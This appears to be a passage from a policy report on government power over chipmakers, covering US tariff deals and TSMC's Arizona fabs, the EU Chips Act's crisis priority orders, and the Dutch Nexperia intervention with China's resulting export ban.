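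Equal terms could still be harder on South Korea, because a quota based on new US fabs would cover little of the memory it sells in the US. In January 2026 Lutnick said memory makers could build in America or pay a 100% tariff. During the shortage that followed, the threat was much weaker than it sounded. Samsung and SK hynix could sell every chip they made, so US buyers would probably have paid most of the tariff.

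Neither agreement has brought much certainty. In late January, Trump threatened to raise the general tariff on South Korean goods from 15% back to 25% because South Korea's parliament had not yet approved the investment. A month later, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the two countries had bargained to reduce. Both countries still had good reason to honor their agreements, because Trump could impose tariffs on chips and cars under Section 232.

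### What the companies have built

TSMC has raised its investment pledges much faster than it has built fabs. It promised $12 billion for Arizona in 2020, then raised the total to $65 billion by 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. It added another $100 billion on 16 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in Phoenix on 4 December 2026. At the ceremony, its chairman, C.C. Wei, announced a further $100 billion for its U.S. expansion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). The status of that sum is unclear. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026) reported that Trump gave the new total as $365 billion but that the company confirmed only $265 billion.

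TSMC's Arizona expansion employs 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers, according to *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026). But only the first fab is in volume production, and the second should start making 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the fifth has no public production date.

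Taiwan has kept its lead over Arizona. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind on that process. The company began volume production of the next generation, 2-nanometre chips, in Taiwan in late 2025. It now plans to bring a still newer process, called A14, to Arizona, but its main research remains in Taiwan. The Taiwanese government also restricts how soon TSMC may take new processes abroad.

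| What US officials wanted | What they had by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A stake in Intel | 9.9%, with no say over production |
| Stakes in other CHIPS recipients | Dropped in August 2025 for companies expanding in the US |
| Half of US chip needs made at home | Taiwan refused; TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips would eventually be in Arizona |
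| One US-made chip for each import | A tariff-free quota for Taiwanese companies, at 1.5 times their new US capacity |
| More TSMC fabs in the US | $265 billion pledged; one fab in volume production, a second due in 2027 |

Samsung's progress in Texas depended more on customers than on tariffs. It announced a fab in Taylor in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but postponed production to 2026 because it had too few orders. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from the Taylor plant through 2033. SK hynix has broken ground on a plant in Indiana that will package HBM. The memory chips will still come from South Korea, so the plant will shorten the supply chain, but South Korea will still control it.

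### Do threats achieve more than seizure?

For a government that wants more chipmaking capacity, bargaining almost certainly works better than seizure. If the US had seized TSMC's Arizona site in early 2025, it would have had one working fab, owed a large sum in compensation, and been in a dispute with the only company able to run the fab properly. It bargained instead, and TSMC kept sending engineers and broke ground on more fabs.

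It is unclear how much of this the threats caused. TSMC had already planned three Arizona fabs before Trump returned to office, and demand for AI chips then grew enormously. Its largest customers are American and wanted a second source outside Taiwan. TSMC would probably have expanded in Arizona anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with less publicity.

Tax relief is another explanation. The US gives chipmakers a tax credit worth 35% of what they invest in US plants, up from 25% before 2026. To qualify, they must begin construction by 31 December 2026, the South Korean outlet iNews24 reported in November. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before that deadline. If all of its $265 billion investment qualified, the credit would be worth about $93 billion. The real figure will be lower because some of the money is for research and for fabs that TSMC has not started. It will still be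 far more than the $6.6 billion grant. Two senators introduced a bill on 19 November to extend the deadline by five years. Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until 2024, argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the US and the credit makes building affordable, so neither can replace the other.

Japan got a fab from TSMC without threatening it. TSMC announced a plant in Kumamoto in 2021 and began production there in late 2024, after about three years. Its first Arizona fab took about four and a half years, though the Kumamoto plant was easier to build because it makes older and simpler chips. Japan paid up to ¥476 billion, or roughly 40% of the cost. In return, it required at least ten years of production and a commitment to raise output when chips were scarce. The subsidy gave Japan more say over production than the US got with its Intel shares.

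Threats also lose force when a government doesn't carry them out. The US threatened a 100% chip tariff in August 2025, but five months later it imposed a narrow 25% one with an exception for the chipmakers' biggest customers. Chipmakers can reasonably guess that the government will not tax the data centres it wants built. Imposing the threatened tariff, though, would raise costs for American AI companies long before new fabs opened. American-made chips are also more expensive already. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan.

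Pressure to invest in the US also creates problems for its allies. Money that South Korea invests there is not available for plants at home, and many Taiwanese worry that other countries will care less about defending them once Arizona can make the same chips. In September 2025, US immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery plant Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia, which left South Korean companies wondering whether they could safely send the engineers their American factories needed.

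These measures are of little use to a defence ministry that needs chips quickly. A fab promised by 2030 supplies no chips in 2026, and a priority order to Nvidia would be much quicker. In the long run, though, every fab that TSMC opens in Arizona is another plant that a US president could give orders to, or even seize. TSMC knows this, which gives it one more reason to keep its research and newest processes in Taiwan.

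## Priority orders under the European Chips Act

The European Union (EU) can also make a chipmaker prioritize an order, but only after its member governments have declared a semiconductor crisis, which they have apparently never done. Most of the companies it could compel in this way accepted the duty in return for official recognition or public money, and none of them makes AI accelerators.

### The law in force and the proposal to replace it

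These powers come from the European Union's *Chips Act* (2023), which is still in force. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed replacing it with the *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The proposal would keep the crisis test and most of the emergency powers, but would apply them to more kinds of company and let the Commission demand information earlier.

The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member governments vote, must both approve the proposal. It went to Parliament's industry committee, according to Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). Parliament's briefing *Chips act 2.0* (2026), updated on 28 October, still describes it as a proposal. Neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have adopted a position by early December.

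| | 2023 Act, in force | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis test | Two conditions | The same |
| Who declares a crisis | The Council, for up to 12 months, with extensions | The same |
| Information requests before a crisis | Voluntary | Compulsory once a serious disruption threatens |
| Recognised companies that must take priority orders | Operators of certain new chip plants | Also some makers of equipment and materials, packaging companies and designers |
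| Maximum penalty for refusing an order | 1.5% of daily turnover per working day | The same |

Plants that the Commission has already recognised would stay under the 2023 rules for as long as their status lasts.

### When a shortage becomes a crisis

A semiconductor crisis exists only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Serious disruptions to the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade in chips within the EU, cause significant shortages of chips or of the materials and intermediate products needed to make them.
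2. The shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use, to the point of seriously harming how those sectors function.

The critical sectors include energy, transport, health, banking, water, food, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, defence and security. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the law doesn't define terms such as "serious disruptions" and "significant shortages", which gives the Commission a lot of room to interpret them.

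The procedure limits that freedom. When a national authority warns of a serious disruption, the Commission calls a meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, made up of representatives from the member governments. If the Commission then finds "concrete and reliable evidence" of a crisis, it may ask the Council to declare one. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

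The declaration lasts for up to 12 months, though the Council can extend it. Priority orders lapse as soon as it ends. Since an advanced wafer takes about three months to make, an order issued in the tenth month might expire before any chips were finished.

### Would a shortage of AI computing power count?

If several European governments wanted 100,000 accelerators for a new AI data centre and Nvidia had none to spare until the following year, the shortage would probably not count as a crisis. Other customers would have ordered more than Nvidia could make, but nothing would have disrupted its production. The governments would also struggle to show that a critical sector was failing, because the new data centre would not yet be providing any service.

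The case for a priority order would be stronger if existing services were in trouble. The Act's critical sectors include defence and digital infrastructure, which covers cloud and data-centre companies. If a cloud company that serves hospitals could not replace broken accelerators, or an army could not repair its air-defence computers, the shortage would be preventing the repair of essential products. The law requires a shortage of particular products that critical sectors already depend on, so a government's argument that falling behind the US or China in AI endangers its security is unlikely to be enough.

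### What the Commission can demand in a crisis

The Commission can ask any company in the chip supply chain about its production capacity and current disruptions. The questions may cover delivery times, expected output for the next three months, and stocks, including those at plants outside the EU. A company that gives false or late answers faces a fine of up to €300,000.

Under the proposal, a European company that gave a foreign government information about its chip business would have to give the Commission the same information. If this rule had applied in 2021, European companies that answered the US Commerce Department's request for supply data would have had to send a copy to the Commission.

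The Commission can give priority orders to three groups of companies:

- companies whose projects it has officially recognised;
- other chip companies that accepted the duty when they took public money;
- companies in the EU that have received a priority order from a foreign government, if that order significantly affects critical sectors.

The proposal reserves recognition for "domestic" companies, a term that includes those from countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing. American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies could therefore qualify, but Chinese ones could not. An applicant must also give an assurance that public service obligations imposed by a foreign government would not prevent it from filling European orders. TSMC or Intel might find this hard to promise, since their own governments could make demands on them in the same crisis.

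Only users in critical sectors, and companies that supply them, can benefit from a priority order. They must also have taken reasonable precautions and still be unable to cope with the shortage. A hospital-scanner maker that had never stockpiled chips might not qualify.

The Commission must hear the chipmaker before it issues a priority order. It may not issue the order if the company lacks the capacity or technical ability to fill it, even by giving it priority. The Commission could therefore not make a producer of power chips start making AI processors. It also may not issue an order that would place an unreasonable economic burden on the company and cause it particular hardship, for example by threatening its survival.

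A company that obeys a priority order is not liable to its other customers for breaches of contract that the order made necessary. If the order takes up a tenth of the company's output, the company can't use it as an excuse for delivering everything else late. Courts in the EU must apply this protection, but a court in California or Taiwan might not. Freshfields advises companies to allow for priority orders in their supply contracts.

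The Commission can also buy chips jointly for member states if at least two of them ask it to. It may pay a company to produce or develop chips in exchange for a priority right to the result. Such deals can also work outside the EU because they rely on the seller's consent. For instance, the Commission could offer TSMC money for a share of its Arizona output, though it would be bidding against American AI companies.

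### What a refusal would cost

The penalty for refusing a priority order is at most 1.5% of the company's daily turnover for each working day. A company with a yearly turnover of €2 billion takes in about €5.5 million a day, so it would pay at most about €82,000 per working day. Over a year of 250 working days, the maximum would be about €20.5 million, or about 1% of its turnover.

If a priority order took a tenth of this company's output, the orders it displaced would be worth about €550,000 a day, nearly seven times the maximum daily penalty. But the company would still be paid for the chips, so its loss from obeying would be the difference in price between the displaced orders and the priority order.

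That difference can be large in a shortage. The buyer that benefits from the order, such as a hospital or power company, pays a "fair and reasonable" price, which may be based on average market prices over recent years. If prices have since doubled, the chipmaker would get €100 million a year for chips that it could have sold for €200 million. Obeying would cost it €100 million, while refusing would cost at most €20.5 million. On these figures, the penalty exceeds the loss only if the order covers less than about 2% of the chipmaker's output.

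The gap would be smaller for a company that sells most of its chips under older contracts at lower prices. A company that took public money might also have to repay some of it if it broke its promise. The European penalty is still stronger than the US fine for ignoring a priority order, which is at most $10,000. American managers also risk prison, however.

### Why the powers have gone unused

The Council does not appear to have declared a crisis during the Nexperia shortage of late 2025, when a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments cut off supplies of simple chips to European carmakers. The Act was poorly suited to that shortage because carmaking is not one of its critical sectors ("transport" refers to services such as airlines and railways). The missing chips were also in China, where the Commission could not order anyone to release them.

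The proposal would also help carmakers by letting the European Commission classify exposed industries as "risk-prone" and, if they ignored its advice, require them to stockpile chips or find a second supplier. The Commission gives carmakers and data centres as examples, so it might one day make data-centre companies keep spare chips.

The 2026 memory shortage was more widespread, but the EU has no large DRAM maker that the Commission could have given an order to.

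### The dispute over the powers

Industry groups have argued that companies, not governments, are primarily responsible for resolving a shortage, and that crisis measures must not undermine free trade. A practical objection is that officials may not know who needs chips most, especially if buyers inflate their orders, as some allegedly did in 2021.

The European Commission replies that critical sectors must be able to keep working during a shortage, and that no other measure is as effective as priority orders. It also presents the orders as a last resort and argues that joint action works better than 27 sets of national measures. This argument is reasonable when the orders supply hospitals and power grids, which may be unable to outbid AI companies for chips.

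The Commission wants information earlier mainly because its evaluation of the 2023 Act found that the EU knows too little about chip supply chains to be well prepared for a crisis. It estimates that answering one request would take a large company up to ten working days of staff time and cost about €2,800. Companies are likely to worry more about their trade secrets, as TSMC and Samsung did when they withheld customer details from the US in 2021. Companies that join a new industry-run data platform would not have to answer individual requests before a crisis.

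Priority orders could also discourage companies from investing in Europe. The risk seems limited, because most companies accept the duty voluntarily and get something in return, such as a decision on their building permits within 12 months. But a company can also avoid the duty by turning down recognition and public money. Freshfields expects the wider range of companies covered to be among the most debated parts of the proposal.

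### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

The loss of Taiwan's chip production would very likely count as a crisis. Freshfields considers a similar case, a severe disruption at a chipmaker with about 90% of the world's most advanced production, and concludes that both conditions for a crisis could arguably be met. Even if the Council had a legal basis to act, the Commission would have few useful plants to give orders to.

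The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) defines advanced chip processes as those of 7 nanometres or below. Intel's plant at Leixlip in Ireland is the only large commercial fab in the EU that uses such processes.

| Fab | What it makes | Could it receive an EU priority order? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, Leixlip | Intel's own advanced processors | Apparently not, unless a foreign government had given it one |
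| ESMC, Dresden (70% owned by TSMC) | 12- to 28-nanometre chips, with production due to start in 2027 | Yes |
| Infineon's new fab, Dresden | Power and analogue chips | Yes |
| Proposed EU foundry | Advanced chips, including for AI | Yes, if built and recognised |

Intel does not appear to have sought recognition for Leixlip or agreed to accept priority orders in return for public money. But the US could unintentionally bring the plant within the Commission's reach. If the Pentagon placed a priority order with Intel and Intel passed it on to Leixlip, the Commission could respond with its own order, provided the US order was significantly affecting Europe's critical sectors. Both the US and the Commission would then be requiring Intel to fill their orders first.

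Even so, Intel's Leixlip plant would fill a priority order with Intel processors, not Nvidia accelerators. Moving Nvidia's design there would take a year or more, and the accelerators would still need memory and packaging from outside the EU.

The two Dresden fabs could be more useful for hospitals, power grids and weapons, many of which use older types of chip. ESMC accepted a duty to fill priority orders as part of a deal that included €5 billion in German state aid. However, it relies on its parent company, TSMC, for technology and engineers, so it might have trouble running normally if TSMC were caught up in a war. The Commission could also use a separate 2025 regulation that allows priority orders for defence production.

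Priority orders probably wouldn't apply to ASML, Europe's most valuable chip company. They cover chips, intermediate products and materials, and ASML's lithography machines don't seem to be any of these. The EU could restrict exports of the machines under other laws, but that would only put pressure on foreign chipmakers and would not produce chips for Europe.

The proposal would give the highest priority to building an advanced foundry in the EU, which could eventually make AI chips. The European Commission expects pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033.

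## The Dutch order against Nexperia

In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister gave himself a veto over the decisions of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. He used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. Within two days an Amsterdam court also suspended Nexperia's chief executive. The minister suspended his order after seven weeks, but the court's measures remain in force and have taken much more power from the company's owner than the order did.

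Nexperia makes more than 100 billion transistors, diodes and other simple chips a year, many of which cost only a few cents. Cars, phones, vacuum cleaners and solar panels contain them, and AI servers need similar parts to control their power supply. Nexperia does not make AI accelerators, but its case is relevant to AI chips because the company, like TSMC or Micron, has its headquarters in one country and important plants in others. The case is also a rare example of a Western government overriding a chipmaker's foreign owner in peacetime.

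### A Dutch company with its factories abroad

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom and ships them to Asia, where its plants cut them into chips, package them and test them. In a debate in the Dutch lower house on 4 December 2025, the minister, Vincent Karremans, said that China handled 70% of this last stage, and Malaysia and the Philippines the rest (Tweede Kamer, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*). The Dutch government therefore had authority over Nexperia's headquarters and its parent company, but not over any of its main factories.

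Nexperia was part of Philips and later of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which sold it to Chinese investors in 2017. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, acquired a majority in 2019 and later the rest. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. *Nexperia*, an account of the case by the Dutch law firm AMS Advocaten, puts his stake in Wingtech at 15% and the Chinese government's indirect stake at 30%.

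Other European governments had already acted against the company. In 2022 the UK made it give up a wafer plant in Newport, Wales, and Germany excluded it from a large European subsidy programme. In late 2023 Nexperia asked the Dutch ministry to help it reassure worried customers and suppliers. Nexperia and the ministry discussed an independent supervisory board, a stricter security policy and the sale of a substantial minority stake. From the summer of 2025 the ministry also talked to the Chinese authorities, because some of these changes needed their consent.

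### The US blacklist

In December 2024 the US put Wingtech on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods or technology without a US licence. The listing did not at first cover Nexperia, because it was a separate company. On 29 September 2025 the US issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Apart from some temporary exceptions, suppliers then needed a licence to send Nexperia controlled American equipment, software or materials.

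The minority sale that Nexperia had discussed with the ministry would not have solved this problem, since Wingtech would still have owned more than half of the company. Nexperia needed an exemption, and the Dutch government has said it worked to get one.

The US suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade deal with China. The rule is based on who owns a company's shares, so when in force it would probably cover Nexperia even while a court-appointed administrator holds Wingtech's votes.

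### What the order allowed

On 18 September 2025 Karremans received the first reports that Zhang was moving Nexperia's money, technology and know-how to a foreign company he controlled outside the Nexperia group. On 25 September the minister decided in principle to intervene, and on 30 September he issued the order. Two weeks later he told parliament in a letter that he had acted because the transfers threatened the company's survival and the future supply of chips to Europe's car, electronics and defence industries (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

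The Ministerie van Economische Zaken added in a second letter with the same title, dated 19 November, that Zhang had planned to close or sharply reduce the European plants and research sites once he had moved enough out of them. Karremans called the evidence overwhelming but refused to publish it, citing national security and the safety of his sources. Some members of parliament received a confidential briefing, but everyone else has to rely mainly on the Amsterdam court's findings, which are still provisional.

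The order barred Nexperia for up to a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel, according to *Government intervention*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Nexperia could still ask for permission to make important changes, and the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's supply chain, as the Dutch government explained in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

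The state did not become an owner of Nexperia, and Karremans could not dismiss Zhang or run the plants. He described the state as a supervisor. Nexperia had to continue normal production and exports at every site, but the order did not let him make it produce more chips or put a particular carmaker first. Such an order would help a defence ministry that wanted AI accelerators only if the danger was that their maker would move its machines and designs abroad.

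Karremans wanted to keep the order secret. He told the British, German, US and Chinese governments the day he issued it or almost immediately afterwards, but he told parliament only after third parties disclosed it on 12 October.

### Could the minister have enforced it?

Several members of parliament doubted that the order could have stopped Zhang. Karremans answered that it bound every director and employee, and that Zhang needed other people's help to move anything important. Anyone who disobeyed risked criminal prosecution. Officials could enforce the order themselves, and a court could undo a forbidden transfer. Karremans could also ask the governments of countries where Nexperia had plants to stop machines from leaving.

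These measures work better before a transfer than after it. Karremans conceded that it would be hard to get patents or equipment back from China. *Wingtech Appeals Dutch Decision to Take Control of Nexperia* (Sterling and Meijer, 2025) reports that the state's lawyers, in an earlier letter to the Amsterdam court, had warned of a considerable risk that Wingtech would not obey.

Karremans said his order was like telling a driver not to turn left and punishing him if he did, whereas the court could take the driver out of the car. He pointed out that nobody had moved any more assets between his order and Zhang's suspension. That is weak evidence that the order worked, because only about two days separated them.

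### Why he suspended it

On 4 October China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and some of the company's customers had to halt production. Exports began to recover in November, after the US and China reached their trade deal. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. He told parliament that the suspension was a diplomatic gesture, and that he would not have made it if China had not eased its restrictions first. The court's measures also made the suspension less risky, because Zhang was no longer in charge.

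Nexperia still had to inform the minister if it moved production equipment or know-how between its sites. But he had suspended his veto, although he still thought the order had been justified. China controlled the plants that finished most of Nexperia's chips, which gave it more bargaining power than the Dutch government got from its authority over the headquarters.

### The court case

The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, hears disputes inside companies. It can order an inquiry into suspected mismanagement and take temporary measures. On 1 October 2025, the day after the minister's order, several Nexperia directors asked it for both.

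The directors accused Zhang of a conflict of interest over WingSkySemi, a Shanghai wafer maker that he controlled. They said he had made Nexperia order $200 million of wafers from it for 2025, although Nexperia needed at most $80 million worth. They said he had also tried to dismiss European managers who opposed him.

The court had suspended Zhang by 2 October, although such decisions usually take weeks. In further rulings that month, it appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote on the board and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator.

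| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The minister | Nexperia directors |
| Interest it protects | Supply of chips to the Netherlands and Europe | The company and its business |
| Chief executive | Stayed in office | Suspended |
| Shares | Unaffected | All but one under an administrator |
| Company decisions | Minister could block or reverse them | Temporary director has the deciding vote |
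| Position in early December 2026 | Suspended since November 2025; one-year limit has passed | In force, with further measures since November 2026 |

The Dutch government insists that the two procedures were completely separate. Legally, they were, since the directors brought the case and the judges made their own assessment. But the state joined the case as an interested party, and its lawyers urged the court to act quickly. Karremans also thought his order might have encouraged the directors to go to court, though he said he did not know.

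One opposition member, Van der Lee, argued that the minister should have waited for the court and so avoided a bigger clash with China. Karremans replied that he could not be sure the directors would go to court and not withdraw the case later. He also said that he could not himself ask the court to suspend a director. Dutch law allows a public prosecutor at the court of appeal to request an inquiry in the public interest, but that would have taken time and left the outcome to the judges.

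### The ruling of February 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, and ordered a full investigation. According to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, one of the main grounds was that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. There were also signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, abandoned agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers.

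The court said it would appoint two investigators and that such inquiries often take more than six months. The investigators will examine Nexperia's choices in the talks about making it appear less Chinese and more European, according to Bits&Chips' *Court orders probe into governance at Nexperia*. The court has so far found only grounds for doubt, but if the investigators' report shows mismanagement, it can dismiss directors or annul company decisions.

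The temporary measures stayed in place. The court stressed that it had not expropriated the shares, which still belong to Yuching Holding, a Wingtech subsidiary. Yuching kept one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information. But it has lost the main power that a controlling owner normally has, which is to choose who runs the company.

### The search for new investors

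In autumn 2026 the court-appointed officials began to look for a lasting solution. Wingtech told the Shanghai Stock Exchange on 4 November that the officials wanted to split the group. Under the plan it described, Wingtech would keep the Chinese subsidiaries and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech rejected the plan as expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

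On 11 November the court confirmed that the officials may approach investors about either a majority or a minority stake. A majority sale could free Nexperia from the US subsidiary rule. But Dutch inquiry law gives the court no clear power to sell an owner's shares permanently. The officials might instead have Nexperia issue new shares to an investor. This would reduce Wingtech's percentage without taking any shares from it, though Wingtech would see little difference between that and a forced sale.

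The court also barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's partnerships, financing and licensing, and ordered it to withdraw two claims in a Chinese lawsuit. The court called Wingtech's conduct an "abuse of law". Wingtech says breaching most of these obligations carries a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total.

A daily fine would reach the €100 million limit after 20 days. Even the full €300 million is less than a tenth of the 26.8 billion yuan (roughly €3.4 billion) that Wingtech paid for Nexperia, so Wingtech might decide that defying the ruling is worth the cost. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported that Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China. Nexperia would probably have to collect any fines from Wingtech's property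 in Europe, the most valuable part of which is Wingtech's stake in Nexperia.

### How much did US pressure matter?

The order came one day after the US extended its blacklist to Nexperia, so many people suspected that Washington was behind it. Further evidence came from court papers published in October 2025, which showed that US officials had told Dutch diplomats in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to get an exemption.

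Karremans acknowledged talks with the US that summer but denied being pressured to issue the order. He said he had not taken instructions from any country or consulted one, and that the US rule had played no part in his decision. The dates partly support him, since he decided in principle four days before the US published the rule.

But the ministry and Nexperia had known for months that such a rule might be coming. The court found signs that Zhang changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". The US may therefore have helped cause the crisis without asking for the order. If Nexperia was about to lose American supplies, Zhang had a reason to build up production in China, and the Dutch government had a reason to stop him from using Nexperia's money and patents to do it. This explanation fits the known facts better than a secret American instruction does, though such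 an instruction remains possible.

Wingtech sees the intervention as geopolitical bias. It pointed to an investment of about $200 million to modernise the Hamburg plant as proof that it meant to stay in Europe. Dutch officials found no evidence that the modernisation had begun, according to Bits&Chips' *Wingtech demands restoration of Nexperia ownership*. An announced investment is weak evidence of what Zhang intended a year later, but without the minister's evidence it is hard to judge how close the European plants were to closing.

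### Why a law on goods?

The Dutch government could not use investment screening, which would have been the obvious tool, to reopen Wingtech's purchase of Nexperia. The Netherlands got a general screening law only in 2023. It covers deals going back to September 2020, but Wingtech had taken control of Nexperia in 2019. The government was able to use the law in 2023 to review Nexperia's own purchase of Nowi, a Dutch start-up, and allowed the deal. Screening is also designed for takeovers, not for stopping a chief executive from gradually moving money and know-how out of a company.

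Karremans said the other options were nationalisation or emergency powers, neither of which he had considered. A temporary veto was mild compared with those, but Chen and Wang argue in *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* that the Dutch measures were disproportionate and amounted to indirect expropriation, which takes away the benefits of ownership but not the title. Their argument is weaker against the order than it looks, because they blame the government for removing Zhang and transferring the shares, when the court did both. They also claim that the government had approved Wingtech's purchase, although the Netherlands had no general screening procedure at the time.

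A better objection is that the Act was the wrong law. The Act lets a minister give orders to keep goods available for an emergency, for example by forbidding their owner to use them up or move them. Van der Lee accepted that Nexperia was in danger but saw no sign that its chips were about to run out. Karremans answered that Europe and China had depended on each other for these chips, and that Europe's supply would become insecure if Europe still depended on China but China no longer depended on Europe.

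That is a reasonable economic argument, but it stretches a law about goods. An order to leave machines and wafers where they are fits the Act's wording well, but control over patents and staff dismissals fits less easily. Karremans also overstated his case by writing that Nexperia was the last company able to make older types of chips in Europe, since Infineon and STMicroelectronics make many there. In the debate he limited the claim to the kind of chips Nexperia makes.

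If his reading is right, the Act could matter more for the lithography company ASML, whose main factory is in the Netherlands. A minister could forbid it to move equipment or know-how abroad and send Dutch inspectors to check. Such an order would be much easier to enforce than the one against Nexperia, though ASML would still need parts from Germany and the US.

### Has a court reviewed the order?

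No court appears to have ruled on whether the minister's order was lawful. In the Netherlands, a company normally has to object to the ministry first and can go to an administrative court if the ministry rejects its objection. Wingtech objected on 21 October 2025 and added complaints on 10 November. Sterling and Meijer reported that it called the order an unprecedented and disproportionate "deprivation of property" without a legal basis. The ministry does not seem to have published a decision on the objection.

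The Enterprise Chamber stated in February that its ruling did not concern the minister's order and that the order had played no role in its decision. Wingtech's appeal of 26 November 2025 challenged the court's first measures, which Wingtech considered flawed partly because of the state's role in the case, according to Just Auto.

The order's one-year limit passed on 30 September 2026, so a court could decide there is nothing left to review. A ruling that the order was unlawful could still help Wingtech support a claim for damages.

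## China's response to the Nexperia order and the claims that followed

Four days after the Dutch minister issued his order, China stopped Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finished about 70% of the company's chips, from exporting. Carmakers in North America, Asia and Europe ran short within weeks. China relaxed the ban in November 2025, but by then Nexperia had split into two businesses that no longer supplied each other. The Dutch headquarters and Wingtech, the Chinese owner, are now suing each other, and Wingtech has threatened to claim $8 billion from the Dutch state.

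### The export ban and its effects

On 4 October 2025 China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished and half-finished parts. Nexperia's wafers came mostly from Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments left from a single packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The head of the Chinese unit gave that figure in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). It fits what the Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament about the Chinese plants as a whole.

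Nexperia holds only about a tenth of sales in its markets, and several rivals make similar parts. But carmakers need months to test a replacement part, and a car with one part missing can't leave the factory.

- Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut production in the US and Canada. It expected to lose about 110,000 vehicles and ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit.
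- Nissan planned to make about 900 fewer cars in one week of November at its plant on the Japanese island of Kyushu.
- Bosch and ZF, two German makers of car parts, cut working hours at some of their plants.

DutchNews' *Wingtech demands €6.8b compensation for Nexperia intervention* (2026) reported that production came to a standstill in countries such as Germany. That probably overstates the damage in Germany, where the big carmakers mostly kept their assembly lines running.

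President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. In the trade truce that followed, the US suspended its subsidiary rule and China agreed to let the chips be exported. On 9 November the Chinese commerce ministry exempted exports for civilian use. It kept the underlying controls, so it could withdraw the exemption later, and the exemption did not cover chips for weapons. The Dutch government, whose order had set off the ban, took no part in the Busan talks. It suspended the order ten days after China announced the exemption.

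### How the company came apart

In October 2025 managers at Nexperia's Chinese unit told employees to follow local instructions and said they could refuse orders from the Netherlands. The Dutch company had the formal right to replace these managers because it owned the Chinese subsidiaries. But a Chinese company acts through its official seal and a legal representative named on a public register, and an owner who wants to change the representative has to register the change with the local authorities. The Dutch headquarters accused the managers of misusing the seals and opening bank accounts without permission, but had no way to take the seals or the plants from them.

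On 26 October the headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. It said the Chinese unit had not paid for them, while the Chinese unit said the headquarters owed it about 1 billion yuan. Nexperia later said the Chinese unit had refused wafer deliveries, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership invoking China's anti-sanctions law* (2026). When China began to allow exports again, Dongguan was short of wafers and Hamburg had lost its main packaging plant. Some customers reportedly bought wafers in Europe themselves and had them packaged in China.

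This split did more lasting damage than the ban. In early January 2026, nearly two months after China exempted civilian exports, Honda halted production at plants in Japan and China because it was still short of chips.

The headquarters has since been adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. It removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its books as of 1 October 2025 and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Of this, $448 million was goodwill, the amount by which a company's purchase price exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Operating income before one-off items was still about $414 million.

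The company's revenue fell by only 1% in 2025, to $2.04 billion, but it still had its Chinese plants for nine months of that year. *闻泰不愿向荷兰认输，但时间不多了* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts revenue outside China at $389 million for the third quarter of 2026. The headquarters has survived the loss of its Chinese plants, but that revenue is about 24% below the company's quarterly average for 2025.

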